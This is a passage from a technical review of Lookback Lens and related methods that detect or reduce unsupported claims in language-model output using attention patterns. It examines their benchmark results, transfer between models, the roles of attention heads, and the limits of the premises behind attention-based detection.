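In the abstract, Chuang and colleagues write that their classifier is "as effective as a richer detector" based on the model's entire hidden states, or as a text-based entailment model. This is fair for marked spans. When trained and tested on answers, hidden-state classifiers from the three layers they tried scored 89.6 to 92.0, against 91.2 for Lookback Lens. When trained and tested on summaries, Lookback Lens led by more than five points, but on transfer the hidden-state classifiers from two of the three layers did slightly better, scoring 83.0 and 84.7 against 82.0.

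For windows, the figures don't support the claim that Lookback Lens is "as effective" as a detector trained on hidden states. It is about ten points worse on the training task and seven to ten points better on transfer. Someone with labels for the exact task might prefer hidden states, if the same-task scores can be trusted. Lookback ratios would work better on a new task, but either detector would be weak there.

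"Entire hidden states" also overstates the input, since the main comparison uses one layer at a time. In the appendix, Chuang and colleagues joined four layers into a list of 16,384 numbers and, separately, pooled all 32 layers into a list of 4,096. Neither version scored above 59.2 on window transfer. They did not join all the layers because more than 100,000 inputs would have made training extremely slow.

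All of these scores come from single runs, which Chuang and colleagues attribute to limited computing power, and the paper has no error bars. The instructions for their released code include sample output, which allows a rough check. The transfer scores in that output match the paper's to within 0.1 points, but the same-task score for marked spans in summaries is 87.2, compared with 88.8 in the paper.

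Gaps of a point or two between detectors, such as 82.0 against 83.0, therefore shouldn't count for much. The gaps of seven points or more on windows are harder to attribute to chance. Still, the sample output comes from the same method on the same two datasets, so it can't show how much the scores would change with new articles or a second round of labelling.

### Moving the detector to a larger model

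A detector trained on the 7B model can't be applied directly to Llama-2-13B-chat, which has 1,600 heads and no obvious match for each head of the smaller model. Chuang and colleagues ran both models on the same text and fitted a linear regression that predicts the 7B model's 1,024 ratios from the 13B model's 1,600. The 7B classifier then takes the predicted ratios as input. Fitting the regression requires text that both models have processed, but no labels for the new model.

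The text was the 7B model's answers, so the 13B model was reading another model's output. Chuang and colleagues had given this as a reason to avoid HaluEval, but here it was the only way to make the two sets of ratios comparable.

On transfer between tasks, the borrowed classifier scored 73.5 and 78.2 on marked spans, well above guessing but below the 84.0 and 84.3 of a classifier trained directly on the 13B model. On windows, the borrowed classifier scored 58.8 and 60.5, almost the same as the 60.4 and 60.8 of the one trained on the 13B model, mainly because that classifier was itself not far above guessing. The two models belong to the same family, which makes this an easy case for transfer between models.

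Chuang and colleagues also used the window version to guide generation. At each step they sampled eight continuations of eight tokens and kept the one with the best score, which raised the share of XSum summaries that GPT-4o judged correct from 49.0% to 58.6% on the 7B model.

### Why the method needs labels

Lookback Lens needs labelled training data. Its coefficients are fitted to thousands of spans labelled supported or unsupported, and Chuang and colleagues list the need for roughly 1,000 to 2,000 annotated examples among the method's limitations. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) wrongly calls Lookback Lens "an unsupervised approach" that finds contextual hallucinations without labelled data.

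Computing a lookback ratio takes no labels, but interpreting it requires them. In the toy case, a ratio of 0.3 is a bad sign at the first head and a fairly good one at the second, and we need labelled examples to tell which head is which. GPT-4o wrote the labels, so no person had to annotate the training set, but the detector still depends on them and inherits GPT-4o's mistakes.

Other researchers correctly classify Lookback Lens as a trained detector. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (2025) lists it among methods that rely on large annotated datasets, although "large" overstates the size of a dataset whose labels cost $28. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (2026), a study of errors in image captions, separates detectors with no fitted parameters from trained ones and runs Lookback Lens with its logistic regression.

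Bar-Shalom and colleagues point out that the best detectors based on a model's internals typically need a new labelled dataset and new training for every new model. Lookback Lens can instead use a mapping between models, like the one from the 13B model to the 7B model. That mapping lowers AUROC on marked spans by about six to ten points in transfer between tasks, even though the two models belong to the same family.

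## Why attention leaving the passage should signal an unsupported claim

Chuang and colleagues built their detector on a hypothesis: unsupported claims are related to how much the model attends to the supplied text. Bar-Shalom and colleagues restate it more strongly. On their reading, a token is more likely to be unsupported if the model produces it while attending mainly to its own earlier output. Neither team sets out the reasoning step by step, but it needs five premises:

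1. A fact in the passage can reach the position where the model is writing only through attention.
2. Particular attention heads do this fetching.
3. The attention weights of these heads track how much they fetch.
4. When the heads fetch little, the next words come from the model's own earlier text and from knowledge it stored in training.
5. Words from those two sources are unsupported more often than words fetched from the passage.

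If all five hold, low attention to the passage in the right heads should predict an unsupported claim.

### Premise 1: passage facts travel through attention

This follows from the design of a standard transformer, whose feed-forward layers operate on the current position alone, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains. A feed-forward layer might supply the year Yellowstone became a national park, but it can't retrieve from the passage which days are free this April.

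However, a fact can travel from the passage to the word being written in more than one step. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) cut selected heads off from the evidence in the prompt once the model had begun to write, but any evidence that had already moved to other positions stayed available. Low attention to the passage when the model writes a word therefore doesn't prove that the passage had no influence on that word.

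### Premise 2: some heads do the fetching

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, searched for heads that copy words from the input to the output. They hid one sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and asked a question that only this sentence answers. A head copies a token when the token it attends to most is in the needle and is the same token that the model writes next. The head's *retrieval score* is the share of needle tokens it copies.

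Wu and colleagues ran about 600 such tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and counted every head with an average score above 0.1 as a *retrieval head*. About 3% to 6% of heads qualified in each model, which would be 30 to 60 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7B. Between 45% and 73% of heads scored zero.

Disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads dropped every model's score on the needle test below 50 out of 100, while disabling 50 random heads did much less damage. On questions about news articles too recent for the model's training data, disabling retrieval heads cut F1 by up to 23.1%, and disabling random heads made no significant difference. This is good evidence that a few heads do most of the copying.

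The heads that retrieve information change from token to token, though. Wu and colleagues found 12 heads in a long-context version of Llama-2-7B that were active on every needle, while weaker heads responded only to certain tokens. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked the heads in Llama-3.1-8B one token at a time. An average of 13 heads retrieved at any one step, but 238 different heads did so at some point. The heads active at a given step had an overlap of only 0.35 with a fixed list of the 20 best retrieval heads, and 0.28 with the heads active at the next step, where overlap is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either.

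Lin and colleagues also disabled exactly the heads that were retrieving at each step, which reduced accuracy far more than disabling the same average number of heads from the fixed list. As they disabled more of each step's retrieving heads, some heads from the fixed list began to retrieve in their place, but accuracy still fell from 1.0 to 0.0 by the time 20 were disabled.

Lookback Lens gives each head one coefficient for all tokens, so it can't account for a head that matters at some tokens and not others. A head that fetches "April" but not "Sunday" gets the same weight at both words. Averaging over a span then dilutes the signal from the one step where the head mattered.

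The needle test also detects only exact copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) argues that it can therefore miss heads that paraphrase or reason over the text. In the national parks example, a model that writes "279 sites are free all year" has subtracted 128 from 407, so no head could have copied "279" from the passage. The paper instead chooses heads by how much attention passes between the question and the context. *DySCO* (2026), a method that rescales attention while the model writes, uses these query-focused heads because they generalize better across subjects and tasks.

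### Premise 3: the weights track the fetching

In the needle tests, the retrieval heads were always active when a model found the needle, and partly active or inactive when it missed.

A large attention weight doesn't guarantee a large contribution to a head's output, because the output also depends on the value vectors, as the formula in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) shows.

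A second problem is specific to the lookback ratio. Wu and colleagues found that when a model made up an answer, its retrieval heads attended mostly to the first token of the input, the usual attention sink. The lookback ratio counts that token as part of the prompt, so it can be just as high when the heads attend to the sink as when they attend to the needle.

Most attention to distant text isn't copying. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) surveys all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B on stretches of 2,048 tokens from four novels. Nearly half of the heads mainly read distant content, and most of the others move information over short distances. Excluding the weight on attention sinks, 8.1% of the attention went to the previous token, 18.1% to the seven tokens before it, and 17.3% to function tokens at least 65 positions back. Only 1.5% went to an earlier occurrence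 of the current token and 1.7% to the token that followed its last occurrence, which are the two patterns closest to copying. These shares may differ when a model answers from a passage, but a lookback ratio adds all these kinds of attention together.

### Premises 4 and 5: what the model writes when its heads fetch little

One of the needles was the claim that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. With its retrieval heads disabled, the model still wrote fluent English but recommended going to the beach. With only some of the heads disabled, it mentioned the sandwich but left out the park. Wu and colleagues also found the retrieval heads inactive in failures that occurred with no heads disabled.

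They also tested tasks that need no passage. When Mistral-7B-Instruct answered exam and maths questions directly, disabling retrieval heads made little difference, presumably because the answers came from stored knowledge. When it reasoned step by step first, disabling them hurt its performance significantly, because the model had to keep referring back to the question and its own earlier steps.

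That last result counts against a simple reading of premise 5. The model's earlier text can also support a claim. If the model has already written that there are 407 sites and that 128 of them charge a fee, it can work out that 279 don't by attending only to its own words, and the claim is supported even though the lookback ratio is low. Stored knowledge can also agree with the passage, and it supplies much of the grammar and phrasing of any answer.

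Unsupported claims can also come with strong attention to the passage. In some needle tests, the retrieval heads were active but focused on the wrong part of the text, so the model extracted something irrelevant. The model made this kind of error in the RAGTruth answer about 3D ultrasounds, where it took "weeks 20 to 32" from the passage and attached it to the wrong claim. The five premises give no reason to expect low attention in such cases, so they fit invented details better than details taken from the passage and misused.

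### Which heads and layers carry the signal

Chuang and colleagues tested how the signal is distributed among the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-2-7B-chat. They ranked the heads by their coefficients in the full detector, trained new detectors on only the highest-ranked heads, and tested each on the task it was not trained on. With all heads, the detector's AUROC on marked spans is 0.853 for summaries and 0.820 for answers.

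| Heads used | Summaries, 10 heads | Summaries, 100 heads | Answers, 10 heads | Answers, 100 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest coefficients, either sign | 71.2 | 82.8 | 79.2 | 81.1 |
| Most positive only | 65.1 | 75.4 | 66.3 | 74.4 |
| Most negative only | 59.5 | 74.4 | 66.4 | 73.0 |

Chuang and colleagues conclude that the predictive power is not concentrated in a few heads, which is right for summaries but not for answers. A detector limited to ten heads, about 1% of the total, scores 14 points below the full detector on summaries but within three points of it on answers. On both tasks, adding the other 924 heads to the top 100 raises the score by at most 2.5 points.

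A second test used four layers at a time, or 128 heads:

| Layers | Summaries | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 69.6 | 64.0 |
| 5–8 | 75.6 | 70.1 |
| 9–12 | 75.4 | 68.3 |
| 13–16 | 81.2 | 78.2 |
| 17–20 | 80.8 | 78.2 |
| 21–24 | 64.4 | 73.1 |
| 25–28 | 66.0 | 74.4 |
| 29–32 | 66.4 | 71.4 |

Layers 13 to 20 are the most useful on both tasks. Detectors that use later layers do much worse on summaries than on answers, which suggests that what they learn from those layers on question answering doesn't transfer well to summarization.

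The strongest positive heads could plausibly be retrieval heads, but Chuang and colleagues did not compare the two sets, so it's unclear whether Lookback Lens relies on the heads that Wu and colleagues identified.

### Negative heads

In the fitted detector, a higher lookback ratio is evidence of a supported claim on some heads and of an unsupported claim on others, which have negative coefficients. Averaging the ratio over all heads would lose this distinction, because it treats a higher ratio as a good sign on every head. A detector restricted to the 100 most positive heads scores about seven points below one that uses the 100 heads with the largest coefficients of either sign.

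In the toy detector with coefficients of 3 and −2, raising both ratios by 0.1 increases the total by only 0.1, because the positive head adds 0.3 and the negative head subtracts 0.2. Raising only the negative head's ratio lowers the total. More attention to the prompt can therefore make the detector more likely to judge a claim unsupported, depending on which head the attention comes from.

Chuang and colleagues show the pattern in one answer to a Natural Questions item, in which the model added the unsupported phrase "and in Germany in the 14th century". While it wrote the phrase, the ten most positive heads had lower lookback ratios, especially the top one, and the ten most negative heads had slightly higher ratios. They caution that the detector's prediction depends on all the heads together.

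They conjecture that positive heads tie the answer to the context, while negative heads keep it consistent with what the model has already written and so should attend more to the generated text. The negative coefficients could also have a purely statistical explanation. If the ratios of two heads both drift upwards as an answer grows, a regression can give one head a positive coefficient and the other a negative one to cancel the drift. The negative head would then correct for length, not keep the text consistent. Matys and colleagues found that many heads are strongly correlated with one another, which makes this a real possibility.

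The test with negative heads alone can't show which explanation is right, because each detector was free to choose new coefficients. A score of 74.4 shows that these heads carry information, but not in which direction. But the simple rule fails as a way to combine heads under either explanation. Mi and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing heads according to how much their ratios differ, in either direction, between correct and incorrect answers.

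### Attention to the preceding token

*Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova et al., 2026), a paper on a different detector, offers some support for the consistency conjecture. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B answered a question about what Henry VIII is holding in his portrait. The correct answer is gloves and a dagger, but the model included a falcon. Head 25 in layer 29 gave a fairly high weight to the immediately preceding token throughout the answer, except at the word "falcon", where the weight dropped sharply.

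They call heads like this one *uncertainty-aware heads*, and find them without labels by taking the head in each layer with the highest average weight on the preceding token. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions without passages, this weight was clearly higher in correct answers than in incorrect ones. Averaging over all heads in the layer mostly hid the difference. The difference was large for the preceding token, smaller for the one before it, and almost zero for earlier tokens.

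These results fit poorly with premise 4 if it means that attention moves from the passage to the model's own text when something goes wrong, because in these heads attention to the model's latest word falls. Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest that the model then relies less on the immediate context and more on expectations about what usually comes next.

Such a head could show up as a negative head in Lookback Lens. Suppose the prompt has 100 tokens, the model has generated ten, and the head divides its weight equally between the prompt and the generated text. Its lookback ratio is 0.09. If its weight on the preceding token drops by 0.3 at a wrong word and that weight moves to the prompt, the ratio rises to 0.29, so a higher ratio would be a warning. This depends on where the lost weight goes, which Vazhentsev and colleagues did not measure. If it moved to earlier words of the answer, the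 ratio wouldn't change.

The two methods also use attention weights from different steps. The weight that drops at "falcon" comes from the position of "falcon", after the model has chosen the word, as in the alignment that Matys and colleagues recommend. Chuang and colleagues use the weights from one step earlier. Much of the new evidence concerns questions with no passage, though Vazhentsev and colleagues give examples of similar patterns in summarization and translation.

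Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, tried to connect the two ideas. The original method computes a confidence for each token as

$$c_t = \alpha p_t + (1-\alpha)\,a_t\,c_{t-1},$$

where $p_t$ is the probability the model gave the token, $a_t$ is the selected head's weight on the preceding token, and $\alpha$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Hajji and colleagues replaced $a_t$ with the average weight on the input tokens. They report that this version is better suited to answers that contradict or go beyond the input, while methods that compare several sampled answers work better on gaps in stored knowledge.

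This looks like support for the lookback idea, but attention has little effect on the score in this formula. The average weight on 500 input tokens can't exceed 1/500, or 0.002, so the second term is negligible and the score depends almost entirely on token probabilities, unless $\alpha$ or the token's probability is very small.

### Prediction and cause

A detector needs only a reliable association between attention and unsupported claims. The five premises also offer a causal explanation, which is harder to establish. Suppose a user asks when Yellowstone became a national park and the news item doesn't mention it. Attention to the passage may be low because the heads have nothing relevant to retrieve, and the model may also supply a year from memory. The missing fact would cause both, so low attention would predict the unsupported year, but making the model attend more to the passage couldn't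 give it a date that the passage doesn't contain.

When Wu and colleagues disabled certain heads, the model failed to retrieve the needle, which shows that those heads have a causal effect. But they had chosen heads that copy needles, so we can't infer from this result how many ordinary unsupported claims arise in the same way.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-guided Attention Map Editing*, changed attention during ordinary summarization and question answering. They write that Chuang and colleagues had demonstrated that a lack of attention to the context can cause unsupported output, though the earlier results show only that the two go together. Their own method, Guided Attention Map Editing (GAME), is a more direct test:

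1. The model writes eight tokens.
2. A classifier trained on lookback ratios scores them.
3. If the score is too low, GAME adds a bias to the heads' raw attention scores before they become weights, and the model writes the eight tokens again.
4. This repeats until the classifier accepts a version or the attempts run out, in which case GAME keeps the version with the highest score.

GAME's bias pushes a head's attention towards the prompt when the classifier's gradient for that head is positive and away from it when the gradient is negative. It has little effect on heads whose gradient is close to zero. For logistic regression, the gradient has the same sign as the head's coefficient.

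The table shows results for Llama-2-7B. The XSum column gives the percentage of summaries that GPT-4o judged free of unsupported claims, and the other column gives the percentage of Natural Questions responses that contain an accepted answer.

| Version | XSum | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| No editing | 49.0 | 71.2 |
| Same push for every head | 53.9 | 71.7 |
| Push according to each head's sign | 59.0 | 73.2 |

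With 1,000 examples per task, each of these percentages has a margin of error of about three points. The gains on Natural Questions are therefore too small to interpret, but the ten-point gain on XSum is substantial. Using each head's sign worked better, which is further evidence that one rule for all heads is wrong. Strong edits also degraded the model's output. At a bias strength of 5, ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the reference summaries, fell from 0.168 to 0.062, and on Natural Questions any strength above 2 produced nonsense.

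These gains don't show that attending to the passage reduces unsupported claims, because GAME combines editing with selection. Every edit that changes the text gives the classifier another version to choose from. Chuang and colleagues' guided decoding, which uses selection without editing, had already reached 58.6 on XSum. Editing reached 59.0 in about a seventh of the running time, which is a practical advantage but hardly evidence that editing has a separate effect on accuracy.

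The bias also falls mainly on the wrong tokens. Wang and colleagues set it to $1/i$ for the token at position $i$. At strength 2, this multiplies the first token's weight by 7.4 before rescaling, the tenth token's by 1.22 and the hundredth's by 1.02. The bias therefore mostly raises attention to the opening of the prompt, where the attention sink is, and has little effect on a passage of several hundred tokens. Wang and colleagues also tried an equal bias on every context token, which is closer to what the five premises imply. It scored 54.3 on XSum, better than no editing but 4.7 points below the version that favours the opening.

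Finally, Wang and colleagues used a single classifier, trained on Llama's attention, for all their models, including Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. There is no reason to expect a head in Phi-3-mini to play the same role as the Llama head with the same number. Even so, the share of acceptable XSum summaries rose from 50.4% to 52.3%. That gain is within the margin of error, but if it is real, at least some of the benefit doesn't come from editing the right heads. A cleaner experiment would edit only the attention to the passage, generate once, and leave out the classifier. *COMPASS* (2025) describes a design that edits only the weights on the context, but it still relies on a detector to predict when the risk is high enough to act.

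### A signal in the feed-forward layers

*A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) found little sign of a stable attention signal. The researchers gave a separate "observer" model an article followed by a sentence, then trained a logistic regression on the observer's hidden state at the final full stop to predict whether the article supports the sentence. This linear probe reached an F1 of up to 0.99 on news summaries.

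They then estimated how much each attention head and feed-forward layer of the observer contributes to the probe's score. They multiplied each component's output by the gradient of the score, which measures how the score responds to a small change in that output. They averaged the results over the 100 examples in each dataset that the probe most confidently marked as unsupported. The heads' contributions fluctuated around zero, and the highest-ranked heads differed between datasets. On all three datasets, feed-forward layers 7 and 8 pushed the score towards "unsupported" and layer 9 pushed it back.

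This challenges the idea that a fixed set of heads tracks support, but the study's design weakens the challenge. The observer read sentences it had not written, and what it computes when checking them may differ from what happened in the model that wrote them. GPT-4.1 or o4-mini made up the unsupported sentences on instruction, and Chuang and colleagues had rejected that kind of data for training.

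The probe in this analysis also read layer 10 of Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers, so later layers could not contribute to its score. The lookback ratios worked best in layers 13 to 20 of Llama-2-7B's 32, which correspond in depth to roughly layers 17 to 26 of Gemma-2-9B. The analysis left out all of those layers.

A strong signal in the feed-forward layers also doesn't conflict with premise 1. A feed-forward layer can respond to a clash between a sentence and the article only after attention has brought information about the article to its position. Different heads may bring this information for different facts, as the step-by-step results of Lin and colleagues would suggest, and each head's average over 100 examples would then be close to zero.

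O'Neill and colleagues also tested for a causal effect in a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, by adding the probe's direction to the hidden state or subtracting it at the start of each summary. With strong addition, 86% of summaries contained unsupported content, as judged by GPT-4.1. Strong subtraction lowered the rate to 35%, but 84% of the summaries produced this way repeated themselves. Changing the hidden state without editing any attention weights can therefore also change how often a model makes unsupported claims.

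## Attending to a passage and using it

A lookback detector relies on a model attending more to the passage when the passage supports what it writes. The five premises explain why this should often be the case. But a model can attend to the right sentence and misstate it, or write something the passage supports while attending mostly to its own earlier words. The table gives an example of each combination of attention and support.

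| Lookback ratio | Supported answer | Unsupported answer |
|---|---|---|
| High | Passage: the average monthly benefit is rising by 59 dollars to 1,907 dollars. Answer: it will be 1,907 dollars, up from 1,848. | Passage: the parks are free on Saturday and Sunday, in a park week from April 18 to April 26. Answer: they are free on April 18–19 and 25–26. |
| Low | The answer has already given Yellowstone's free days as Saturday and Sunday. It adds: visitors to Yellowstone will therefore pay no entrance fee on Sunday. | Passage: Doug Ducey signed a law that lets Arizonans order their own lab tests. Answer: "Texas Governor Doug Ducey" signed it. |

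The Yellowstone answer is an invented example, and the other three come from RAGTruth summaries that Ogasa and Arase reprint. Their positions in the table are based on what a model would have to read at that point, not on measured ratios.

A token has a separate lookback ratio for each attention head, so "high" and "low" refer to the ratios of the heads that fetch information. Bar-Shalom and colleagues plotted the ratios for all 1,024 heads at one unsupported token. In Llama-2-7B, the ratio for head 13 of layer 30 was close to the maximum. In Mistral-7B, which has the same number of layers and heads, the ratio for the same head was almost zero. Across all heads, the two models' ratios were uncorrelated (r = 0.04).

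Some cases are hard even in the two cells where the ratio gives the right signal. The passage doesn't include the figure 1,848, so no head can copy it. The model has to find the rise of 59 dollars and subtract it, which should keep attention to the passage high. Ogasa and Arase's own detector, which uses attention among the words of the answer, wrongly flagged this figure. It also missed "Texas Governor". The passage contains nothing for the model to fetch for "Texas", so the ratio may well drop there, but the next words are a name that the model has to fetch from the passage. An eight-token window would average the ratio over both.

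### The right sentence, misstated

April 18 to April 26 is nine days and includes two weekends. The model seems to have worked this out from the start and end dates and overlooked the statement that entry is free on only two days. It had to read the passage to get the dates, so its retrieving heads may attend to the passage as strongly as they would for a correct answer.

An answer can also attach a fact to the wrong subject. The same news item mentions the sequoias of Yosemite and the geysers of Yellowstone, so a summary that praises "the geysers of Yosemite" is wrong even though it uses only words from the passage. If a head moves 0.3 of its weight from "Yellowstone" to "Yosemite", its lookback ratio stays the same because its total weight on the prompt doesn't change. AggTruth's passage sum and entropy also stay the same, because they don't depend on which passage token receives which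 weight. Its two other measures compare heads with one another, so they would change only if the other heads in the layer didn't shift their weight the same way.

RAGTruth's annotators labeled contradictions separately from invented details, which allows a rough check. The table shows the percentage of unsupported tokens that two detectors found. Ogasa and Arase's detector uses attention from Llama-3-8B, and the other is Llama-3-8B fine-tuned to mark unsupported text.

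| Task | Inventions, attention | Inventions, fine-tuned | Contradictions, attention | Contradictions, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 74.4 | 63.8 | 4.0 | 7.8 |
| Summaries | 46.5 | 43.7 | 16.4 | 18.6 |
| Business descriptions | 50.5 | 51.6 | 64.7 | 43.7 |

On answers and summaries, the attention detector finds far fewer contradictions than inventions, as expected if a model reads the passage while misstating it. But the fine-tuned model, which reads the text itself, has the same weakness, so attention can't be the whole explanation. The number of examples may matter more. The test answers contain only 501 contradicting tokens and 4,742 inventing ones, while the business descriptions contain 3,580 contradicting and 3,118 inventing. The attention detector also caught the wrong park dates almost exactly, missing only the word "on". A misstatement can therefore be detectable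 from the attention among the answer's words, even if the lookback ratio doesn't show it.

In *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*, Li, Han and colleagues (2025) report that errors are associated with heavier attention to some of the supplied facts. The passages listed facts from a film database, such as a film's title and release year. For 5,000 answers from Llama-2-7B-chat, they took the attention on the facts that link the question to the correct answer, subtracted the attention on everything else, and averaged over all heads.

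Wrong answers did score higher on this measure, but only by 0.18 standard deviations. A detector that used nothing else had an AUROC of 0.55 on Llama-2 and 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B. The direction also depended on a second measure, the similarity between the model's internal vectors for its answer and for the supplied facts:

| Similarity to the facts | Wrong answers, high attention | Wrong answers, low attention |
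|---|---|---|
| High | 9.5% | 5.0% |
| Low | 10.9% | 22.2% |

When the similarity was low, heavier attention was associated with half as many errors. The result is therefore weak evidence that attending to the right facts is a bad sign, though it shows that attending to them doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

The measure is also hard to interpret. Its median of 0.727 means that about 86% of all attention fell on the linking facts, which is surprisingly high for an average over every head, since attention sinks usually absorb a large share. The measure also compares attention to some of the supplied facts with attention to everything else, while the lookback ratio uses a different split.

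A model can also attend to a fact and then leave it out of its output. *Attention Reveals More Than Tokens* (2025) examined models that first write down the relevant facts from a long text and then reason from them. The models' attention identified the relevant facts more reliably than their written lists did. An omission isn't itself an unsupported claim, but it can easily lead to one if the model draws a conclusion from the incomplete list.

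### Weight and influence

The point that a large weight need not mean a large contribution, because the value vectors matter too, goes back to Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, who wrote a head's output as

$$y = \sum_j a_j\, f(x_j).$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at token $j$, and $f$ turns it into a value vector and then into the form that the head adds to the current position. Token $j$ contributes $a_j f(x_j)$, and they measured the size of this contribution by its length, $\lVert a_j f(x_j)\rVert$. A token with a large weight contributes almost nothing if its transformed vector is very short.

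They tested this on BERT, an older transformer that doesn't generate text, using 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. In the head where the transformed vectors varied most, their lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Punctuation and the markers that BERT places around the paragraphs received very large weights but contributed little. For the marker that separates the paragraphs, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06.

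The attention sink at the start of a chat model's prompt may behave the same way. The earlier head put 0.9 of its weight on the sink and had a lookback ratio of 0.91. If the first token's transformed vector were only a twentieth as long as the others, multiplying each weight by the length of its vector before averaging would lower the ratio to 0.59, much closer to the 0.5 of uniform attention.

Ogasa and Arase tried this adjustment in their own detector. They trained it once on raw attention weights and once on weights multiplied by the vector lengths, and measured F1 for single tokens on RAGTruth:

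| Task | Llama-3-8B, raw | Llama-3-8B, adjusted | Qwen2.5-7B, raw | Qwen2.5-7B, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 56.3 | 55.6 | 50.6 | 48.7 |
| Business descriptions | 55.3 | 55.2 | 55.2 | 55.4 |
| Summaries | 42.7 | 44.5 | 41.5 | 39.9 |

The adjustment changed the score by less than two points in every case. On summaries it helped with one model and hurt with the other, so there is no sign of a general benefit.

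This doesn't settle whether the adjustment would improve a lookback detector. Ogasa and Arase use only attention among the answer's words, so their features leave out a sink at the start of the prompt, where the adjustment should matter most. They also take the attention weights from a second model that reads the finished answer, not from the model that wrote it.

Length is also an incomplete measure of influence, because a long vector can push the model towards any word, or towards none in particular. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, take direction into account. Their method, LOCOS, scores heads by what they write instead of where they look. A model chooses its next token by comparing its final vector with a fixed vector $u$ for every token in its vocabulary. LOCOS measures how far each attended token pushes the model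 towards the correct one:

$$\phi_j = a_j\; u\cdot f(x_j).$$

In their illustration, the answer to a question is the name "Yuki", and the relevant words in the text are "Eiffel Tower". One head puts a weight of 0.30 on these words but writes nothing that points towards "Yuki", so its contribution is about 0. Another head puts a weight of only 0.08 on them but contributes 1.3. A method that uses only attention weights would wrongly pick the first head.

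LOCOS scores an attention head by adding up its contributions from the sentence that holds the answer and subtracting its contributions from the rest of the text, rescaled to the same length. Gema and colleagues disabled the heads with the highest scores and tested the model on questions whose answers can't be copied directly from the text. On Qwen3-8B, disabling 50 heads reduced the overlap with the correct answers (ROUGE-L) from 0.401 to 0.000. Disabling the 50 heads that scored highest on Wu and colleagues' copying test reduced it to 0.292. Recall of stored facts and simple arithmetic stayed near normal.

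In a further control, Gema and colleagues tested how much the written content adds by keeping the LOCOS procedure but replacing each contribution with the bare attention weight. With 50 heads disabled, removing the heads selected by LOCOS did more damage than removing those selected by attention alone on Qwen3-8B (0.000 against 0.148) and Qwen3-32B (0.077 against 0.346). The two methods were about equal on two of the six models. On Gemma-3-27B, with 20 heads disabled, the attention-only selection did more damage (0.118 against 0.369). Attention weights are therefore a usable but unreliable guide to which heads matter.

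Gema and colleagues designed LOCOS to find attention heads, not to detect unsupported claims, and the calculation requires the correct next token. A detector could use the token that the model actually wrote, but this would only measure whether the passage pushed the model towards that token. A passage can influence an answer without supporting it. For example, the passage may have pushed the model strongly towards the extra dates in the park summary, in which case even a perfect measure of influence would miss the error.

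### Supported text with little attention to the passage

Much of any answer consists of words that join facts together, such as "as part of" or "which means that". In *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) call these *linking* tokens, and call the words that carry information from the passage *substantive* tokens. They traced each generated token back to the earlier tokens that influenced it by working backwards through the whole network. Linking tokens depended mostly on earlier words in the same sentence, while substantive tokens also depended on distant text.

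Unsupported fragments depended more on the model's earlier answer and less on the passage. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model writes substantive content as if it were linking text. If so, a detector that only measures dependence on the passage may fail to distinguish an invented detail from a harmless connective.

To reduce this noise, they trace only nouns, verbs, negations and names. A lookback detector averages over every token in a span, including the connectives. Its training data contain many supported connectives, so the classifier can partly learn to adjust for them, but it receives only attention ratios and cannot directly tell a connective from a date.

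Filtering out connectives doesn't help with repeated facts, because a model can *relay* them, copying a fact from the passage into its answer the first time and from its own answer the next. Suppose a head puts 0.80 of its weight on a 900-token prompt and 0.20 on 60 generated tokens while the model writes "128" for the second time. Its lookback ratio is 0.21. If the model instead copies the number from an earlier sentence of its answer, and the head moves 0.30 of its weight from the prompt to that sentence, the ratio drops to 0.06, even though the number is equally well supported.

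Relaying also passes on errors. If the answer has listed four free days instead of two, the model can write "on all four days" by attending to its own list, just as it could write "on both days" after a correct list. The attention may look the same in both cases. The ratio at the later words then shows only that the model is repeating itself, and the error can be detected, if at all, only where it first appeared.

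A fact can also reach the answer through the question's tokens, which can gather it before the model writes anything. Measures of attention to the passage alone miss this route. *MicroLens* (2026) uses a *lens*, a technique that translates a model's internal vectors into words, to examine Gemma-3-4B as it names the capital of the country where a landmark stands. At the question mark, the lens ranked "Canberra" first from layer 25 of 34 onwards, long before the model wrote "Australia" in its reasoning. The model drew on stored knowledge, so the example shows that question tokens can hold an answer, but not how often they hold facts from a passage.

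### Long reasoning before the answer

Many current models write hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. The lookback formula counts all of this as generated text, including any quotations from the passage. A model can attend closely to the passage while it reasons, then write a fully supported answer by attending to that reasoning.

Long reasoning also makes the ratio drift further when a head's share of attention on the prompt stays fixed. A head that keeps 0.10 of its weight on a 900-token prompt has a ratio of about 0.004 after 30 generated tokens and 0.27 after 3,000. A classifier trained on short answers would treat these as very different levels of attention.

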